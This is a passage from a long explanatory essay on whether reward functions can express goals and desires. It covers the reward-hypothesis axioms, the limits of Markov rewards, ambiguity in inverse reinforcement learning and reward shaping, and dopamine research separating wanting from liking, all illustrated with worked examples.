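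*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a reward can express a goal. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some point on, the histories it leads to always rank higher. The reward must be "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, but the discount rate may differ from step to step. On these assumptions, a reward that matches the ranking exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms, four from von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth about time. For each axiom, people seem to have goals that violate it.

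Completeness fails for a judge who wants to be both just and merciful and can't rank a harsh but just verdict against a lenient one. Transitivity is more likely to fail in a group than in one person. Suppose Nora ranks tea above coffee above water, her boyfriend ranks coffee above water above tea, and her brother ranks water above tea above coffee. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to water, and two prefer water to tea. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle like this to show that no single reward can fit some pooled preferences. Whatever rewards the drinks get, the differences sum to zero:

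(tea − coffee) + (coffee − water) + (water − tea) = 0.

To match the majorities, all three differences would have to be positive.

Bowling and colleagues show that independence and continuity both fail for some goals that include a limit on an average. Suppose Nora wants the nicest tea she can get while spending no more than £3 a day on average. A £3 tea scores 5 for niceness, a £4 tea scores 8, and the free tea at her office scores 1. The £4 tea is over budget, so she prefers the £3 tea. Now suppose she must choose between two lotteries, each giving her an even chance of the free tea or one of the paid teas. The lottery with the £3 tea costs £1.50 and scores 3 on average, and the lottery with the £4 tea costs £2 and scores 4.5. Both are within budget, so she prefers the lottery with the £4 tea, which violates independence.

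She also ranks the free tea between the other two, so continuity requires some lottery over the £3 and £4 teas to be exactly as good to her as the free one. But any chance of the £4 tea raises the average cost above £3 and makes the lottery worse than the free tea. A parent who would not accept any risk to a child for any sum of money also violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents an axiomatic framework for goals with strict priorities of this kind.

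The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says how an earlier step may affect the ranking of what follows. Take two courses of events, A and B, and put the same step t before each. The preference for t-then-A over t-then-B must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues express this without assuming any measure of strength. With w = 1/(1 + γ(t)), the agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

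w(t then A) + (1 − w)B ~ w(t then B) + (1 − w)A.

If all five axioms hold, the utility u of a history that starts with t and continues with h is

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is how the value of Nora's cold kettle came to −1 + 0.9 × 10.

A taste for variety violates this axiom. Nora may prefer tea to coffee at lunch, but not if she had tea at breakfast. So does wanting to return favours, since whether it is good to buy a colleague lunch depends on who paid last time. The axiom also excludes anyone to whom a difference between outcomes matters more when it comes later, because γ(t) can't exceed 1.

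Bowling and colleagues discuss a wish for steadiness. Suppose a waiter earns 0 or 1 on Friday with equal chance, and on Saturday can choose to work and earn 1 or stay home and earn 0. He scores each plan by its average total minus four times the variance. If he always works on Saturday, his total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the plan scores 0.5. If he works on Saturday only after earning 0 on Friday, his total is always 1, so the plan scores 1. He should therefore base his Saturday choice on what he earned on Friday, but a reward that depends only on the Saturday choice can't make him do so.

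*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and examines its scope. It argues that evolution is goal-directed in an open-ended way that the reward hypothesis was never meant to cover.

### Keeping to the same side

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no state-based reward captures. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, or a similar ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they prove that some environments have tasks that no such reward captures.

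One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction". Suppose a delivery robot drives down two corridors in turn, and Alice doesn't mind which side it uses as long as it uses the same side in both. The robot can tell which corridor it is in but has no record of which side it used before. Let a and b be the rewards for driving on the left and right in the first corridor, and c and d the rewards for left and right in the second, after any discounting.

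| First corridor | Second corridor | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a + c | Yes |
| Right | Right | b + d | Yes |
| Left | Right | a + d | No |
| Right | Left | b + c | No |

Suppose "always left" and "always right" are both optimal. Since always left earns at least as much as left-then-right, c is at least d. Since always right earns at least as much as right-then-left, d is at least c. So c equals d, and by the same reasoning, a equals b. All four policies then earn the same total, so the two unacceptable ones are also optimal.

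Letting the acceptable policies earn different amounts doesn't help, because each must still earn more than both unacceptable ones. Always left earns more than left-then-right only if c is greater than d, and always right earns more than right-then-left only if d is greater than c, so no reward function can satisfy both conditions. Each policy here produces exactly one trajectory, so the proof covers all three definitions of a task.

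*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) generalises the point by showing that, for any state-based reward, the optimal policies are all those that pick only from a fixed list of good actions in each state. So no such reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is always playing any one of the three. A footballer who wants her penalties to be unpredictable has a goal of this kind.

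Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more frequent as the policies in a set became less alike.

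In their other example, someone wants to be the sort of person who would return a lost wallet, though she will never find one. Two policies that differ only in what she would do with a wallet lead to the same events, so they earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude this goal by assuming that policies matter only for the histories they produce. That assumption is reasonable for engineering, but many people care about what they would do in situations they never face.

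### What memory repairs

The natural reply to the corridor proof is to give the robot a memory. If its state in the second corridor includes the side it used in the first, Alice can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues give a general method that assumes only the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They set the reward for each step to the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

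Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent may have to remember all of it. With two possible actions at each step, there are just over a million sequences of twenty actions, and a learner will hardly ever see the same one twice. Researchers therefore try to add only the memory that a task needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which keep track of a limited number of facts about the past. In one example, an agent that reaches a market gets a reward of 1 if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, point out that such machines typically can't count, so they couldn't handle "put out as many cups as guests have arrived" for an unlimited number of guests. Their own version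 can count because it uses a language with built-in memory.

Another repair is to use several rewards at once. The robot could receive +1 for driving on the left in the first corridor and −1 for doing so in the second, with a required total of exactly zero. Only the two acceptable policies meet this requirement. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), some combination of rewards can characterise that set. Logical formulas about what happens over time are a further option, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that these formulas and state-based rewards each capture some rankings that the other misses.

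Adding memory cannot help with the judge, the divided household or Nora's tea budget, because their goals violate the first four axioms. Memory also changes what a reward is. Abel and colleagues concentrate on state-based rewards partly because several sciences treat reward as the immediate worth of a situation, like the price of a solar panel. Once the reward for driving on the left depends on what happened ten minutes ago, it no longer measures what driving on the left is worth in itself.

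### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. Econometricians do much the same under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one success they report, researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on the estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust say both fields face the same basic problem, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

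The simplest reward function that fits Nora's behaviour gives zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including hers. Another function gives 1 for the action she takes in each state and 0 for every other action, which makes her behaviour the only optimal one. This is the trivial utility function, and a sleeping cat or a falling stone also maximises a function of this kind. Saying that someone maximises some function is therefore uninformative unless we limit which functions count.

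The trivial function is consistent with the corridor proof. A reward can single out any one deterministic policy, such as always going left, but there are sets of policies it can't single out, including the one that would express Alice's indifference between left and right.

Observers can exclude the zero reward if they assume that people choose noisily. Under Boltzmann rationality, an agent with zero reward picks at random, and Nora doesn't. Her occasional lapses also show which alternatives she finds nearly as good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if an observer assumes only that a learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, the learner's behaviour in general reveals only its preferred action in each state. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can bound the error in the estimated reward, but still can't tell whether Nora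 boils the kettle for the tea or for its own sake.

### Shaping Nora's rewards

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change rewards without changing the best policy, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward r for each step with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

Engineers use this method, called potential-based reward shaping, to give a learner encouragement along the way. In Nora's kitchen, γ is 0.9. Let the potential be 0 when the kettle is cold and when she has drunk her tea, and try two different potentials for the hot kettle:

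| | Original | Φ(hot) = 5 | Φ(hot) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the kettle | −1 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Sit, kettle cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brew and drink the tea | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sit, kettle hot | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Value of boiling, then brewing | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a potential of 10, for instance, boiling earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and drinking the tea earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The best policy is still to boil the kettle and brew at once, because the penalty for leaving the hot kettle cancels the bonus Nora gets for reaching it.

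The additions don't cancel if the designer rewards progress but forgets to penalise setbacks. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner training for a marathon gives herself a point for each minute she takes off the previous day's time, but loses none when she slows down. She can alternate between 40 and 35 minutes and earn five points every other day for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, additions of any other form may change the best policy.

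Recent proofs show that shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity in a standard case, where the observer knows the agent's discount rate and how actions change the state, and the agent chooses noisily. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in this case determines the reward only up to a potential, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. An observer can then settle on one reward by adding a rule, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. If the rule is that sitting always earns 0, only the original rewards in the table qualify. But the rule comes from the observer, and nothing Nora does in her kitchen supports it.

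This ambiguity matters more for wanting than the freedom to rescale utility does. In the original column, Nora puts up with boiling the kettle for the sake of the tea. In the last column, only boiling the kettle has a positive reward, and she drinks the tea because sitting beside a hot kettle is unpleasant. She acts the same way in both, but her intrinsic desires differ. Abel and Ho hold that a reward gets its meaning from how it ranks policies, so on their view all three columns mean the same thing. That may be right for goals, but it is too coarse for desires, since a person who loves boiling kettles wants something different from a person who loves tea.

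Reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one situation can predict different behaviour in another. Suppose Nora has to leave the house the moment the kettle boils, before she can make tea. She will still boil it if boiling is worth 8 in itself, but not if boiling earns −1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general how data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity. The reward in Bowling and colleagues' theorem is unique except for its unit, because their rankings include histories that stop early, such as one that ends with a boiling kettle and no tea.

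The observer may also be wrong about the agent's beliefs, as the economist was about Sam and the wasabi. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's model of the world, and what that means for predicting its choices in new conditions.

### Goals and mistakes

All these methods assume that the observer knows how people get from rewards to actions, whether perfectly or with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They represent a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the whole policy, so there is nothing more to learn from watching. At least four pairs fit Nora's tea-making:

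- She values tea and plans competently.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- She values each action she takes for its own sake, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward for tea is −10, and her planner makes her total reward as low as possible.

Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is free to vary, and choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simplest pair that fits Nora takes 1,000 bits. Running that pair produces her policy. With a few more instructions, perhaps 20 bits, we can specify a planner that always outputs that policy and a reward of zero. So the pair on which she values nothing takes at most 1,020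 bits and is among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also takes only a few more instructions, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of Nora from one in which she wants the opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could rig a language to describe the right pair in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, since it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, an observer who prefers simpler pairs will favour others over the sensible one.

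Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour can't supply them. One approach, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to study people in tasks where the reward is known and learn how their behaviour depends on it. This is sensible, but it assumes that a participant who is told to win a game wants to win it.

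An observer can also mistake gaps in a person's preferences for errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers someone who must repeatedly choose between options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, perhaps at random. An observer who assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that she is error-prone, although she has made no error.

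### Missing evidence or missing facts

One might infer that there is no fact about what Nora wants, and Sutton seems to leave room for this. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when it is useful to an observer to think of it as having one. On this view, if two accounts of what Nora wants are equally useful, nothing could make one right and the other wrong.

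But accounts that fit Nora's behaviour equally well can differ in usefulness. If we assume that she values tea and plans competently, we can predict that she will borrow a saucepan when the kettle breaks. We can't predict this by assuming that she values each of her actions for its own sake, because we would learn which actions she values only by seeing her do them.

The negative account predicts just as well, but it is hardly a rival. Engineers can turn a reward into a loss by reversing its sign and minimising it, and the machine behaves as before. If Nora's planner seeks the lowest numbers, then −10 marks something she pursues, and calling that number her "reward" doesn't show that she hates tea.

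Other cases are harder to resolve. A woman who smokes every evening may want to smoke and do it efficiently, or she may want to give up and be bad at carrying out her plans. Asking her doesn't settle the matter by itself, because her answer is more behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. "I want to give up" is evidence about her desires only if we assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. People make this assumption all the time, generally with good reason, but they can't derive it from behaviour alone.

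Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison works for deciding which of the smoker's choices are mistakes, but less well for determining what she wants, since that is presumably a fact about her whether or not it is good for her.

The conclusion that desires are indeterminate follows from the theorem only with the further premise that two people who would behave alike in all circumstances must want the same things. Two robots might make tea in exactly the same way, though one stores a reward for tea and works out how to get it, while the other looks up its next action in a long table. The theorem doesn't distinguish between them because it concerns only their policies, but an engineer who opened them up would find the difference. The theorem therefore shows that behaviour is insufficient evidence of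 what someone wants, but leaves open whether there is more to wanting than behaviour reveals.

By opening up the robot that plans, the engineer could also see which column of rewards it uses, and so whether its program assigns the positive reward to tea or to boiling the kettle, but would still need a reason to call the stored number a desire. It isn't obvious that Nora has a stored number at all. If her brain contains nothing that distinguishes wanting tea from wanting ten minutes away from her desk, there may be no fact about which of the two she wants for its own sake.

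## Reward signals in the brain and the difference between wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have looked inside animals for numbers like the one the engineer would find in the robot. They have focused largely on dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. Many researchers think it carries an error signal that the animal learns from, and others think it makes things attractive, though journalists often call it the brain's pleasure chemical.

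### Learning that a sound predicts food

Suppose a rat hears a sound and gets food two seconds later. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, is a way to learn this connection by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the prediction error at time t as

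δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t).

Here V is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come, and r(t) is any reward it receives before the next estimate. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

new V(t) = old V(t) + αδ(t).

Suppose the food gives a reward of 8, α = 0.5, and γ = 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value. The rat predicts reward when the sound starts and again a second later, and both predictions begin at 0. Because the sound comes without warning, the rat expects nothing just before it. On the first trial, the food produces an error of 8 − 0 = 8, which raises the later prediction to 4. On the second trial, the rat's expectation rises from 0 to 4 a second after the sound starts. This produces an error of 4 before any food has come, which raises the prediction at the sound to 2. The food then produces an error of only 8 − 4 = 4.

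| Trial | Error when the sound starts | Error one second later | Error when the food comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After many | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in each row add up to 8, so learning moves the error from the food to the sound without changing its total size. If the food doesn't come after learning, the error at the time it was expected is 0 − 8 = −8.

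The rule also explains an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, if an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat does not learn that the sound predicts food too. The rat already expects the food when it sees the light, so there is no error to learn from.

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Schultz and colleagues compared this error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Most neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or got a drop of fruit juice, and the burst was the same for both. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth had no such effect. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. At first the neurons fired after the reward. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired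 at the light and no longer at the reward. If the monkey made a mistake and got no reward, their firing rate dropped well below its resting level exactly when the reward was due.

These results match the first and last rows of the table and the −8. The match is impressive because engineers already used the same rule to train machines. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) still describes dopamine neurons as sending a prediction error to large parts of the brain. But the 1997 model takes the reward r(t) as an input, so it can't explain why juice is rewarding. It also needs a separate label for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of those moments.

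A prediction error is a poor candidate for a desire. A trained monkey presumably wants its juice as it reaches for the lever, yet the error is zero when the juice arrives as expected. The estimate V is more promising because it stays high from the light until the juice. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) attributes a similar idea to McClure, Daw and Montague, who proposed that a cue's attraction for an animal is just the value the animal has learned to attach to it.

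### Rats that liked sugar and would not eat

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that the word "reward" covers three processes that usually occur together. The first is learning what predicts what. The second is "liking", the pleasure reaction to a taste or other reward. The third is "wanting", or incentive salience, which makes a reward or its cue attractive, so that it grabs an animal's attention and draws the animal towards it. They put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because they think both can occur without conscious pleasure or desire.

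Most experiments don't separate liking from wanting, because researchers measure how much an animal eats, chooses or works for something and assume it likes whatever it pursues. Berridge and Robinson measured liking from facial and bodily reactions instead. Newborn babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Researchers can squirt a solution into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, even if the rat wouldn't have sought it out.

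Berridge and Robinson used this method to test the neuroscientist Roy Wise's theory, which he later withdrew, that dopamine produces pleasure. They injected the brains of 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats with severe damage of this kind can still walk, chew and swallow but will starve beside a dish of food, so the researchers fed them by tube. Twelve rats refused all food throughout the first round of tests. These twelve had lost an average of 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, two regions that dopamine neurons supply. Three of them had lost more than 99 per cent in both.

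The twelve rats showed as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also reacted normally to quinine. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of them a new sweet drink three times, and after each drink an injection that made them ill. Their reactions to the drink changed from liking to disgust, as they did in healthy rats. In a third experiment, the drug diazepam increased liking reactions to sugar in both groups. Berridge and Robinson concluded that animals need dopamine for incentive salience, but not for liking or for learning new likes and dislikes.

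The evidence on liking is strong, though only three rats had lost nearly all their dopamine in both regions, and one of those went on showing liking reactions to the drink that had made it ill. The conclusion about learning is weaker. The experiment showed that the rats could learn to dislike a drink, but the paper left open whether they could also learn to like one. The experiment also didn't test whether they could learn that a sound predicts food, which is the kind of learning the temporal-difference model describes. But a lack of learning can't easily explain why the rats stopped eating, since they had learned about food long before they lost their dopamine. Schultz and colleagues could reply that their signal may influence choices directly as well as train the animal.

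Wanting can also increase without liking. When Berridge and a colleague electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, rats ate avidly but showed no more liking reactions than before and, if anything, more disgust. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Berridge and Robinson argue that addictive drugs can make incentive salience excessive in people without a matching increase in pleasure. The distinction also matters to philosophers, since Carolyn Morillo's theory ties desire to pleasure and Timothy Schroeder's ties it to reward-based learning.

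A forum post, *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, suggests that ordinary learning could cause wanting and liking to diverge. A beginner at golf may be annoyed with himself after nearly every hole but keep playing because an occasional good shot has rewarded him. On this account, someone can want what he mostly dislikes, but only if it has rewarded him at some point.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found wanting in rats that had never had such a reward. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author on the earlier papers.) Each time a metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, the rats got a squirt in the mouth of a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A squirt of sugar solution followed a second lever, which had a different sound, and nothing followed a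 third. The rats got the solutions whatever they did. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats hurried to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, although pressing it had never delivered salt. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again.

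Most of the rats also showed liking reactions to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. Liking and wanting therefore changed together, and the experiment separates both from what the rats had learned about how salt tasted to them.

A stored, or cached, value can't produce this result. It changes only when the rat experiences a new prediction error, and the rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything. The absence of salt couldn't have made the lever attractive either. Suppose the salt is worth −4 and training has brought the lever's value to −4 as well. When no salt arrives, the error is 0 − (−4) = 4, and with α = 0.5 the lever's value rises to −2, then to −1, and so on towards 0. A rat that learned this way might come to ignore the lever, but it would never run to it. Storing separate values for different bodily states wouldn't help, because the rats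 had never been short of sodium and so had no value stored for that state.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have remembered what the lever predicted as well as how bad it had been. A cached value of −4 alone could stand for salt, quinine or an electric shock, but a rat that remembers saltiness can evaluate it again when its body changes. Many "model-based" theories allow an animal to predict specific outcomes, but they usually assume that it values each one by how good it was in the past. These rats had only unpleasant memories of intense salt, so they must have worked out a new value for it.

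Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a formula for this. It adds a factor κ, which depends on the animal's bodily state and is specific to each appetite:

Ṽ = r + log κ + γV(next),

where Ṽ is the incentive salience of the cue and r is the reward learned with it. If the animal's state is the same as in training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and the learned value stands. Suppose a lack of sodium raises log κ for salt to 6. The lever, with nothing further to come, then goes from −4 to 2, while κ for sugar stays at 1 and the sugar lever keeps its value.

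When a change of appetite doesn't reverse a reward's sign, Zhang and colleagues multiply r by κ instead. Multiplication wouldn't work here, because −4 times any positive number is still negative, and a negative multiplier would make the most disgusting solution the best one. For example, if three solutions are worth −1, −4 and −7, multiplying by −1 gives 1, 4 and 7, which reverses their order. Adding 6 gives 5, 2 and −1, which preserves it.

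The formula shows how a bodily state could combine with learning, but it doesn't determine κ. The value of 6 was chosen because the rats approached the lever. If their approach were the only evidence for Ṽ, the case for it would be much weaker.

### Evidence beyond approach

Zhang and colleagues describe recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region through which many reward signals pass. Rats learned that one tone predicted very salty water and another predicted sugar. At first the neurons fired strongly only at the sugar tone. When the rats lacked sodium for the first time, the neurons fired as strongly at the salt tone, before the rats had tasted any salt in that state. A tone has no location to approach, so approach movements can't explain the firing.

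In another experiment with rats, a first cue predicted a second, and the second predicted sugar. The first cue carried the most new information, so a neuron that tracks prediction errors should respond most to it. The sugar gave the most pleasure. The second cue, which came just before the sugar, drew the rats most strongly to the dish. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, mainly strengthened the neurons' response to the second cue, as expected if they tracked incentive salience.

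Other accounts of dopamine explain part of this evidence. One is that dopamine makes all of an animal's responses more vigorous, but then the rats in the salt study should have approached the sugar lever more eagerly too, and they didn't. Another account treats reward as a fall in bodily drive, as it was for Nora's first cup of tea. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies this theory to dopamine responses to salt. The theory fits recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), where the taste of salt lowered the firing of rats' dopamine neurons under normal conditions and raised it above the response to sugar when the rats lacked sodium.

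Homeostatic theories have an advantage over κ, since they derive the new reward from the size of the shortage. But the salt lever appeared without any salt, so these theories can explain why it became attractive only if the lever reminds the rat of salt and the rat then evaluates salt by its present needs.

The amount of dopamine in someone's brain is not a measure of how much she wants something. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) notes that both blocking a pathway from the dopamine area to the nucleus accumbens and artificially exciting the dopamine neurons reduced how much salt sodium-starved animals consumed. Perhaps the timing of the signal matters, or its contrast with the background level.

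### Whether the brain has a scale of value

All of this assumes that the brain assigns values to things. Neuroeconomists often go further and say that it puts tea, money and an evening off on a common scale and compares them. Part of the argument for a common scale is that it would make choices easier. Someone choosing between flats has to weigh rent against space and location, and could do so more easily with one number per flat. There is also evidence from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, where some neurons fire in proportion to how good an offer is. Their firing also changes with how hard the reward is to get and how full the animal is, and variations in it often predict what the animal will choose.

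Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that much of this evidence doesn't establish a common scale. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That response looks like the result of a comparison, whereas values on a common scale are supposed to be the inputs to one. Defenders can answer that neurons have a limited range and adjust it to the options on offer, and they can point to a study by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad in which the responses were more stable.

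A further problem is that a valuable offer also attracts attention and makes an animal prepare to move, so a neuron whose activity correlates with value may instead reflect one of these. In one study, researchers could tell from a monkey's neural activity which of four amounts of juice a picture promised. But the activity might have differed from picture to picture without representing the amounts on a scale. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test, checking whether the response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres together matches the response to a single offer of 0.2, but they knew of no one who had done it.

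They also argue that people can choose without a common scale. Someone may pick the flat with the lowest rent and compare sizes only if two rents are close. An animal may learn a policy directly, by becoming more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than expected. If four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a learner may end up always pressing the third. Its tendencies to press the levers are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and nobody could tell from these that the fourth lever was just as good.

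An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues supports this view. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winning pair were worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the losing pair −0.25 and −0.75. When people later chose between the 0.25 option and the −0.25 option, they tended to pick the −0.25 option, even though it was worth less. They seem to have remembered which option to choose in each pair rather than what it was worth. This counts against a stable common scale, though a defender of such a scale could say that people had valued each option relative to its partner.

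Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that direct policy learning doesn't get rid of value. They consider policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without storing a value for each one. A simple version changes the policy in proportion to

G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that would make the action more likely, and G is the discounted return that followed the action. A high return therefore strengthens an action more than a low one does.

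The learner can't use the immediate reward in place of G. In Nora's kitchen, a learner that went by immediate rewards would learn to sit, because boiling the kettle is a bother. It has to count the tea as well, which gives a return of 8 as an estimate of the value of boiling the kettle. The learner may discard the 8 after using it. Fox and Loewenstein add that psychologists can easily miss the need for G because many of their experiments consist of single choices followed by a reward. In such experiments, reward and value are the same.

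The two sides partly mean different things by "value". Hayden and Niv argue against value as the worth of a single item on a common scale, and they say explicitly that they don't mean the expected sum of future rewards. Fox and Loewenstein defend that sum, but only for learning. Still, a learner that adds the effort of boiling the kettle to the pleasure of drinking the tea must put both on one scale while it adds them. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning presupposes this. Fox and Loewenstein say that the requirement comes from assuming that animals maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and that researchers should question that assumption. If it is false, the brain may not contain such a value.

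The dispute has limited bearing on wanting. Someone can want tea without being able to rank it against everything else she wants, so the brain could contain desires even if it had no common scale for them. The salt study's result also depends only on a difference between an attractive lever and a repellent one.

### Which variable the wanting follows

When the salt lever first appeared to the sodium-starved rats, no salt had come, so there was no reward. The lever's cached value was −4, and the prediction error was also −4 because the rats had gone from expecting nothing to expecting something bad. Of the variables in these models, only the recalculated value Ṽ, which represents incentive salience, was positive. A second kind of measurement also supports it, because neurons in the ventral pallidum changed in the same direction as the rats' behaviour in similar conditions. If any variable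 in these experiments corresponds to wanting, it is incentive salience.

The match is imperfect. The rats nibbled a metal lever that was no use to them. They lacked salt, and it would be odd to say that they wanted the lever for its own sake. Incentive salience attaches to whatever cue is present, whereas a desire can be for something absent. A rat's different ways of evaluating salt can also conflict. In some earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats that lacked sodium for the first time did not perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted it again. The cue attracted rats at once, but their choice of actions still depended on old memories.

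Incentive salience also varies with cues and bodily states. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, who held that the sight of food attracts a hungry animal far more than a full one. Incentive salience fits the urge Nora feels when she notices a new tin of tea, but not the standing desire she has while asleep. It also fits only one of the desires of a smoker who wants to give up. The packet on the table may have high incentive salience for her, but she also wants to leave it there.

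## What people might be maximising or minimising

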